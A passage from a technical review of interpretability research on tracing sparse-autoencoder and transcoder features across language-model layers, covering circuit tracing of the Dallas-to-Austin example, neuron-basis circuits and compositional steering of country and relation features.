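Laptev and colleagues link the matches layer by layer into what they call a flow graph, which traces a feature back through the model. Errors can accumulate along the graph. If two successive matches each have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine between the first and last directions can be as low as 0.28. The labels also change along the graph. For example, a graph for a layer-12 feature about weddings begins with features for official meetings and agreements. Even when a direction stays the same, its use may change. Cosine similarity doesn't detect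 this because it compares only the directions that features write, not which later components read them.

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether flow graphs help with steering. They chose ten features related to physics, added matching features from other layers, and suppressed them while Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about theoretical physics. GPT-4o-mini rated the text for coherence and for how much it discussed scientific concepts. Suppressing the matched features across several layers removed the topic more successfully than suppressing the original ten, and the result depended less on the exact strength of suppression. When they amplified a topic instead, steering several layers usually made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

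This is decent evidence that matched features share a topic, but weaker evidence that the graph describes the model's computation, because suppressing more features on the same topic would probably help even if none of them caused the others.

### One set of features for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoid the matching step by training a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer. Each layer's activation vector is a separate training example, so a feature has one direction but a separate activation at each layer. (In a crosscoder, it is the other way round.) They then calculate how a feature's activity on a given token is distributed over the layers:

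share of layer l = (activation at layer l) / (sum of its activations at all layers)

The variance of the layer number under this distribution measures how widely the feature spreads across layers. It is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. If a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal weight, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together.

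Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Over 10 million tokens, they measured the variance in the layer at which features were active. The average variance for a single feature was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all features together, so a typical feature was active at many different layers. But the variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's overall variance. For a given token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer depended on the text. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

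One possible explanation is that the model keeps the information but gradually changes the direction that represents it, so a fixed direction soon stops matching. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a "tuned lens", a learned linear transformation that converts each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's. With the lens, features were active across somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained, so such a linear change explains only part of the pattern.

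The SAE's design may explain some of the rest. It allows only 32 active features per token and layer, so a feature can switch off when others become more active, even though its direction is still present in the residual stream. The reconstructions also lose a good deal of information, raising the cross-entropy loss by 0.40 to 0.57 for the Pythia models and by 1.48 for Gemma-2-2B, so the Gemma result deserves particular caution.

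The "panic" chain doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because separate SAEs can learn a slightly different direction at each layer. Lawson and colleagues' method shows where in the model a direction is active, but not which earlier features activated it.

### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

If much of each layer's activity is left over from earlier layers, separate SAEs will spend many of their features on the same information. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to remove this overlap before training. They select a few layers and, for each consecutive pair, fit a linear map plus a constant that predicts the later activation from the earlier one:

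r = h_later − (A·h_earlier + c)

They then train the later SAE on the remainder r instead of on h_later. To reconstruct the full activation, they add the SAE's output to the prediction from the earlier layer's reconstruction.

They compared this with ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B (layers 0, 6, 12 and 18) and on Gemma-2-9B with three different layer spacings. On Pythia, the new SAEs reconstructed 78% to 86% of the activations' variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE read the original model's activations. With 320 active features per layer, replacing all four layers gave a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

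The harder test replaces the layers in sequence, so later SAEs receive activations altered by earlier replacements. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest numbers of active features, and the new ones did better at 160 and 320. On Gemma-2-9B, the new SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half as much as ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37). Even an increase of 0.74 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about half.

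Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the damage adds up across layers:

overinteraction = (loss increase from replacing all layers) − (sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone)

With ordinary SAEs, this was strongly negative, especially with few active features, so the separate increases added up to more than the joint one. With the new SAEs and at least 80 active features, it was much closer to zero. This is encouraging for predicting the effect of editing several layers from separate tests, but the result concerns the errors of whole reconstructions, and the effects of individual features could still interact.

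The gains didn't extend to every use. When the researchers ablated features to remove a misleading cue from a classifier without hurting its performance on the real task, ordinary SAEs scored higher on average at every sparsity level they tried on Pythia.

The remainder r can also leave out some of what the later layers computed. If those layers build a new feature by adding two old ones, the linear map can predict it, so the subtraction removes it along with the information that merely persisted. The subtraction therefore separates what is linearly predictable from what isn't, which only partly matches the distinction between persistence and new computation.

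### From a match to a cause

A few experiments have tested directly whether matched features are causally connected. Balcells and colleagues sampled pairs of features at every level of similarity, ablated the earlier feature and measured the change in the later one. The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures, but the relationship was weak, and they advise treating their graph as mainly correlational. Ablating one feature at a time also misses redundant causes, so some pairs that showed no effect may still be causally connected.

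Laptev and colleagues ran a similar test on about 13,000 active features in layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing the best match by cosine similarity switched off the later feature far more often than removing a random one of the five best matches. In most cases, though, they had to remove all the matched features to switch it off. With no active match left, the later feature often still had about an even chance of staying active, so the matches were missing some of its causes.

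As with the causal trees, a successful removal may show only that a feature persisted, because subtracting a direction from the residual stream will lower almost any later feature that reads a similar direction, even if the layer in between does nothing.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, approach the question from the other end, by finding strong causal effects and asking how many of them cosine matching would have found. They look for triples made up of a feature s in the residual stream before a layer, a feature u in that layer's MLP output and a feature t in the residual stream afterwards. They rank the triples by

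score = (mean of t given s and u − mean of t given s − mean of t given u + overall mean of t) / (standard deviation of t)

which is high when t is more active with s and u together than their separate averages would suggest. Because these averages come from ordinary text, a high score could still reflect what tends to occur together. The researchers therefore ablated u on tokens where s and u were both active, and counted the effect as strong if t changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

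| | Pythia-160M, layer 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 (highest-ranked only) |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects where s and u both have a cosine below 0.7 with t | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Same, with a cosine below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

A high cosine is a fairly reliable sign of a strong effect. In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples where u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. But a search limited to cosines that high would have missed most of the strong effects in Pythia and about half of those in the Gemma sample. It's unclear how much of this difference is due to the models themselves, since the researchers tested only the top-ranked triples in Gemma and the two models' SAEs were trained differently.

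The 88% shouldn't be read as a measure of how much features interact, for two reasons. First, even a small change can count as "strong" for a feature that is rarely active. If t has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a change of 0.63 would count as strong, though it is only 6% of t's activation when active.

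Ablating u changes t's input by the kind of direct contribution that Dunefsky and colleagues calculate for transcoders, which depends on the direction t reads. Cosine matching instead uses the direction t writes, which can be quite different. Some of the missed effects may therefore be ordinary additive contributions that Dunefsky and colleagues' dot product would have found.

Droste and colleagues interpret most of their strong effects as depending on s and u jointly. As evidence, they ablated s in 4,096 of the highest-ranked pairs, and u changed by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of them. This is good evidence that s often helps to produce u. But they measured the effect of u on t only where s was active, so they can't tell whether that effect would have been smaller without s. To find out, they would need to ablate u in the same way on tokens where s is inactive, or compare the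 effects of removing s, removing u and removing both.

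## Tracing a two-step answer through transcoder features and neurons

Droste and colleagues studied single steps in which two features produce a third, but a language model takes many such steps to produce one token. Circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to follow the important steps from a single prompt to its answer. In its best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, has to continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answers "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to find out which it does.

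### Replacing the MLP layers

The main obstacle to tracing is the MLP layers. An SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so following one feature through an MLP layer can produce a circuit too large to work with, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues avoids this by predicting what the MLP layers will output. In each layer l, it computes features from the residual stream x,

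a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) · x(l))

where JumpReLU returns its input if that exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. It then predicts the layer's MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)·a(1) + D(2→l)·a(2) + … + D(l→l)·a(l)

The matrix D(k→l) holds the directions that the features of layer k write at layer l. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it mainly discourages weak activations.

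The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Letting a feature write to several layers shortens the graphs, because much of what passes between layers is repetition, like the "panic" chain in GPT-2 small. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But merging can hide real computation. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other. If the language model does the same, the shorter graph misrepresents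 it.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for the original model's MLP outputs, while the attention layers run as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same token as the original on 50% of difficult prompts. That rate was higher than with ordinary transcoders and rose with the number of features, but it is still too low to make the replacement model a reliable guide to any particular answer.

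### Making the computation linear for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that applies to only one prompt. They freeze its attention weights and normalisation factors. At every layer and token, they also add a constant equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

All activations and logits now match the original model's exactly. This match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the features reach the answer the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation can be exact at that point but drift from the curve elsewhere.

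The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

edge(s→t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight of the edge from s to t sums all the routes from the directions s writes to the direction t reads, including routes through attention heads to other tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, each route only multiplies by constants. The sum excludes routes through the MLP layers' non-linear functions, because the transcoder's features have replaced them. The input to t is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

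The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold applies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 5 and receives 4 from Texas features and 3 from "say a capital" features. Its input of 7 is above the threshold, so its activation is also 7. Removing the Texas features leaves an input of 3, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 7 instead of 4. Removing the "say a capital" features leaves 4, and the activation again falls by 7, instead of 3. The edges correctly show where the 7 came from, but they don't predict the effect of either ablation.

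Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths that lead from it to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

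B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a Texas feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and the "say Austin" feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the output token, that path adds 0.2 to the Texas feature's influence. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer can have as much influence as one that promotes it.

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They also calculate a completeness score, the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors or pruned nodes. The ideal score is 1, unlike for the completeness of a sparse feature circuit. In a graph for one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, while a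 setting that pruned less kept 236 and scored 0.87.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. The researchers sort these into groups by hand, and most of their published diagrams show only the groups. They found no automatic grouping method good enough for all their purposes.

### The route from Dallas to Austin

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which promote a "say Austin" group. Features for the word "capital" promote a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The answer thus depends on both routes, which meet near the end. The graph also contains evidence of a shortcut that coexists with the two-step route.

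After fixing the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups in the original model. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activation. Inhibiting Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

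The most persuasive test replaces the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt that mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, and found a graph of the same shape that passes through California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the other prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the later part of the computation evidently used California as input and produced its capital.

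*MicroLens* (2026) reports the same swap in a different model, Gemma-3-4B-it, using a tool that reads words off the residual stream. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" is among the tool's top five words from layer 6 onwards. "Texas" reaches the last token of the prompt at layer 23, three layers before "Austin" does. Swapping Texas for California at the "Dallas" token again produced "Sacramento". When the swap was made elsewhere, the model named a state instead of a capital. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing both which concept an intervention adds and whether the rest of the computation can still use it.

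Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model did. The Dallas example is one of these successes, so it shows that features can combine in this way but not how often they do.

### How well interventions agree with the graphs

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Adding its direction at each of them during a run could count its effect twice, because the change in one layer may already cause the change in the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally after that range. Within the range, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match the graph's edge because both come from the same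 weights. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, the useful test is therefore whether inhibiting A changes C and the output.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts on the 18-layer model. They compared one feature's influence on another, calculated from the graph, with the relative change in the second feature's activation. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graphs ranked effects by size fairly well, but it gives little information about how accurate those sizes were. The method may also have produced some of the correlation, because each ablation held the altered outputs fixed for two layers beyond the feature's own.

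They also compared the local replacement model with the original by making the same change in both and measuring how later activations shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The local model's predictions of direction became gradually less accurate, while its predictions of size could be very wrong, possibly because it holds the normalisation factors constant. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good predictions of what an intervention will do.

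The case studies look more successful than these measurements partly because their tests were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried several layer ranges and kept the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so they used negative multiples instead. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", reversing the sign of the feature for an acronym's "A" had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect took five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

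In arithmetic, such predictions are only partly right. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, some features track the approximate size of the sum and others its last digit. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 with high confidence, as one might expect if it kept the approximate size but used 9 + 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both results are consistent with separate features for size and last digit, but doubling the remaining digit gives the correct last digit only for the first.

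### What the frozen parts leave out

A graph treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any influence that works by changing them. Suppose an attention head at the last token gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.9 and copies a Texas signal of strength 10 from there, which contributes 9 to a later feature. Suppose also that the weight depends partly on a feature for place names. Removing the place-name feature might lower the weight to 0.1 and the contribution to 1, but the graph has no edge for this effect. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed during their interventions, so those tests would not have detected it either.

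For some prompts, this leaves out the whole explanation. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" had come just before. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as the right year. Further investigation found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they are important. They may act by directing attention, although Ameisen and colleagues regard this as conjecture.

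The graph also omits inactive features. In the earlier made-up example with a threshold of 5, a feature with an input of 4.9 has an activation of zero, so it doesn't appear. Raising its input by 0.2 would give it an activation of 5.1, and it could then affect everything after it. Sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature is off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about a familiar name. To find them, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

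A third gap is the reconstruction error. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace where the refusal came from.

An attribution graph is thus a reasonable account of how one output arose, with known omissions. It predicts the effect of a large change less reliably, because such a change can redirect attention or switch on features that the graph doesn't include. This matters when testing whether features combine predictably, since steering and ablation are often large changes. For example, nobody could have calculated the outcome of the swap from Texas to California from the Dallas graph alone, because the California features aren't in it.

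### A check on GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

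Goodfire, an interpretability research company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. The transcoder had 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. Goodfire drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely tokens. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature directly promoted or suppressed each possible answer.

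The results only partly matched the earlier account:

- The top feature for the answer "18" tends to be active before the larger years in a text, as expected. But it promotes mainly answers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90.
- Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is exactly 11. They look more like entries in a table than parts of a general comparison.
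- One fairly influential feature does the opposite of what the task requires, promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones.
- A further feature promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as after "pros and".

For several features, the passages that activated them suggested one role, but their direct effect on the answer suggested another. Goodfire tentatively attributes this mismatch to calculating each feature's effect in isolation, without accounting for interactions in the full model. If that is right, these features' separate effects don't reveal their joint effect. Selecting all the features with a single prompt may also have contributed, and may explain why some respond to the number 11 and little else. Another possible cause is that the calculation was designed for components that write one vector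 to the residual stream, whereas each of these features writes several.

The replication is decent evidence that the method finds relevant features in another model without much manual work. It is weaker evidence about how the features work together, because the researchers examined only direct contributions at the last token and didn't test the features by intervening on them.

### Circuits made of neurons

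In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind all of this work that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to serve as units of analysis. Marks and colleagues needed many times more neurons than SAE features on a subject-verb agreement task. Arora, Wu and colleagues close that gap on the same task with two changes.

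In one change, Arora and colleagues count the activations before an MLP layer's second matrix as the neurons. Earlier comparisons used the individual numbers in the layer's output, after that matrix has mixed the neurons together. The non-linear function acts on the activations one at a time, which makes training more likely to put meaningful things in single neurons. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

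The other change is a better estimate of each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues replace integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which scores a neuron v as

score = (v on the original prompt − v on its partner) × (gradient of m with respect to v)

where m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. The gradient comes from a version of the model with frozen attention weights, normalisation factors and non-linear scaling, much like a local replacement model. Where two signals multiply each other, each gets half of the credit. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

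The comparison used the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuits for each sentence type and 40 others to test them. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neurons did about as well as features from SAEs on the MLP outputs. The final tests ran on the original model, with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, so the result doesn't depend on the frozen version being accurate. Neurons have no reconstruction error, while the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

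The connections are less compact than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. The edges describe how the neurons combine, but a person couldn't read a diagram with 100,000 of them in an afternoon, as they could a list of 200 neurons.

For comparison with the Dallas graph, they wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced them in the chat version of the same model. The Dallas question gave a circuit of 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 of these neurons whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match those of Lindsey and colleagues: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the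 model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

Two research teams found the same intermediate step using different models and different units, which is encouraging. The match between the six groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues knew the groups from the earlier work and chose 23 of 257 neurons.

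One layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group affected many questions besides the Dallas one. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the 50 questions. Such regularity would make neurons useful for prediction, although all 50 questions have the same form.

The same researchers automated the grouping in *ADAG* (2026), which reports the output probabilities after steering each group. Many groups hardly mattered on the Dallas question:

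| Group steered | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Western state capitals" | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4% |
| "State name bias" | Austin 94.1%, The 2.8% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |

The label "capital city first token" describes its group's effect well, since steering the group changed the answer from a capital to a state. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group shifted the output in an unsurprising direction, but it would be hard to guess from the label that Austin would remain the most likely answer or that Oklahoma would come second.

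### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. The newsletter thezvi quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They count neuron poles, meaning that a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately:

| Cammarata's description | Estimated share of poles |
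|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. These are his own estimates, and he calls the audits behind them preliminary.

Cammarata's explanation is an alternative to superposition, in which unrelated things share neurons because they rarely occur together. He thinks that most neurons with several apparent meanings started with one and branched out. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

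These examples are a good reason to look harder before calling a neuron tangled. They are weaker evidence for the 90% figure, because someone who searches long enough for a common theme will often find one, and "small related offshoots" leaves room for judgement. A stricter test would describe what each neuron responds to and check how well that description predicts its activation on new text. thezvi calls the work a meaningful contribution but overstated in some ways.

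Even if the 90% figure is right, it describes neurons one at a time, and a neuron that someone understands in isolation may have a different role in combination with others. In the Dallas circuit of Arora and colleagues, one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". Each of these neurons may well have a single main function, but nobody would predict "Austin" from any one of their descriptions. The prediction has to come from how the neurons combine, and the same Houston neuron could contribute to a different answer in another context.

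Cammarata's essay partly answers this objection. He expects understanding to accumulate as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. If he is right, a wrong account of a neuron's part in a combination should eventually conflict with the accounts of the neurons around it. He doesn't claim that labels are sufficient, since he argues that a topic such as deception probably has a finer structure that researchers will have to examine directly. But he is predicting what will happen when the map is nearly complete, and he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

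The existing experiments don't show whether the Texas and "say a capital" neurons keep their separate roles when both change. Arora and colleagues steered one neuron or one group at a time, which shows what each contributes while the others stay as they were. Testing this would require steering both sets of neurons together and comparing the result with their separate effects.

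## Combining country and relation features to change an answer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, changed two groups of features at once and checked whether the model gave the answer that the combination should produce. One group stands for a country and the other for a relation, such as "capital of". If the model is asked for China's currency, replacing the China group with a Nigeria group and the currency group with a capital group should change the answer from "Yuan" to "Abuja". The researchers can name the expected answer in advance, so the test checks a prediction about how features combine. They also wanted a simpler picture than attribution graphs give.

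### Building the groups from a few prompts

Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-2B and public SAEs on the residual stream of each layer, with 16,384 features per SAE. The main task covers ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and main language), with one prompt for each pair. The prompt for China's capital, for instance, gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as examples and ends with "The capital city of China is". Deng and colleagues turn each prompt into a network as follows:

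1. At every layer, keep the features that are among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link a feature to one in the next layer if their activations over the tokens of this prompt have a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these respond to all sorts of contexts. Also remove features that have no links left.
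4. Split the rest into connected components, which are sets of features joined to each other by links, directly or through other features.

The correlation threshold is less strict than it looks because it applies to a single short prompt, whereas Balcells and colleagues calculated their correlations over 10 million tokens. Two features that are active only on "China", which occurs once in the prompt, have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other texts. A component is therefore best understood as a set of features that were active on the same parts of one prompt, not as a chain of causes.

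Each prompt gave around 70 components, according to an earlier version of the work, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). To find the important ones, the researchers ablated each component and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the KL divergence. With p(t) for the original probability of token t and q(t) for its probability after the ablation, this is

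KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

which is zero if nothing changes. Typically only two or three components had a large effect.

Deng and colleagues then had to decide which of these components stood for the country and which for the relation. Automatically written feature descriptions often helped, but none of the components from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. They therefore also looked at how the answer changed after each ablation and chose the components whose effects best fitted a country or a relation. This makes the later tests somewhat easier to pass, because the chosen components had already shown roughly the right effect. Selecting components by their effect is still sensible, since *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features steer much better when researchers select them by their effect on the model's text rather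 than by what activates them.

The components were similar from prompt to prompt. For example, the China component from the capital prompt was identical to the one from the currency prompt. The final China component contains the features shared by all three China prompts, and the final capital component contains the features shared by the capital prompts for all ten countries.

### From "Yuan" to "Abuja"

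For the steering tests, Deng and colleagues used a question with no examples, such as "What is the currency of China?", and told the model to answer in at most two words. They ablated the component they wanted to replace and amplified the new one by raising each of its features' activations by a fraction α of the highest value that feature reached in the original prompts. They set α to 0.10 when changing only the country and 0.40 when changing only the relation. When changing both, they used 0.15 for the country and 0.45 for the relation.

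For China's currency, the most likely next tokens were:

| Change | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Yuan 80%, Ren (as in "Renminbi") 14% |
| Ablate China | Euro 64%, Lira 20% |
| Ablate currency | Yuan 59%, Ren 14% |
| Ablate China, amplify Nigeria | Naira 75%, naira 8.3% |
| Ablate currency, amplify capital | Beijing 97%, Be 0.9% |
| Ablate both, amplify Nigeria and capital | Abuja 70%, Lagos 25% |

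Without the China component, the model still names a currency, but the wrong one. Adding the Nigeria component then supplies the missing country. In the compound test, shown in the last row, the model gives Nigeria's capital even though the question mentions neither Nigeria nor capitals.

Ablating the currency component still left "Yuan" as by far the most likely answer. Ablating the capital component had a larger effect on the capital question, lowering the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to 6.4%. Amplifying the currency component can still make the model answer a question about a capital with a currency, so the component can be enough to change the relation even though the model has other ways to represent it.

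Deng and colleagues ran the steering tests for every combination of countries and relations. As a baseline, they repeated them with only the single most influential feature of each country or relation:

| What they changed | Number of tests | Success with whole components | Success with single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 270 | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 60 | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 540 | 90% | 75% |

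The researchers interpret the gap between the last two columns as evidence that the model spreads a concept over many features. That is plausible, but the single features also did well, and the researchers don't mention choosing a new α for them. Doing so might have narrowed the gap.

The success rate for changing both also varied a lot with the target. It was 100% for capitals, 93% for languages and 77% for currencies. The lowest rate was 22%, for Japan's currency, followed by 50% for the currencies of Poland and Russia and for China's language.

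In Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, the success rates were 93% for countries, 97% for relations and 92% for both. I would be cautious about the 92%, however. It is based on 30 rates, and 28 of them are identical to those reported for the smaller model in the 2025 version, including unusual values such as 11% for Russia's currency. Two different models are unlikely to agree so closely, so this may be a copying error.

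### Where the components sit

Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer. Some, such as China's, extend through nearly the whole model, while Nigeria's lies mainly in the early and middle layers. The three relation components appear only in the second half of the model, from about layer 14 of 26. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things early and more abstract relations later.

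They also ablated each feature of a component separately and averaged its effect on the output, across countries for relation features and across relations for country features. In all three relation components, features in later layers tended to have stronger effects. Country components showed no consistent trend. The 2025 version covers only the country task and presents the stronger effect of later relation features as one of its main findings. The 2026 version adds other tasks. Later features also had stronger effects for past tense and for the first letter of a word, but weaker ones for capitalisation and for the target language of a translation, so the trend is not a general property of relations. Where it does hold, it may be partly because the model has fewer layers left to compensate for a late ablation.

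The components don't show where the model combines the country with the relation, because many of their links probably follow one piece of information as it persists, like the "panic" chain in GPT-2 small. The step that turns "Nigeria" and "capital" into "Abuja" happens somewhere in the rest of the model. The experiment tests whether that step works with new inputs, but doesn't show how the step works.

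### Translations and verbs

Deng and colleagues tried two further tasks. One was translating 11 English words into Spanish, French or German. The other was transforming eight English verbs, by giving a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form or the first letter. The model answered all the original questions correctly, but steering worked less well than for countries:

| What they changed | Translation | Verb transformation |
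|---|---|---|
| Word or verb | 75% | 48% |
| Language or transformation | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 64% | 19% |

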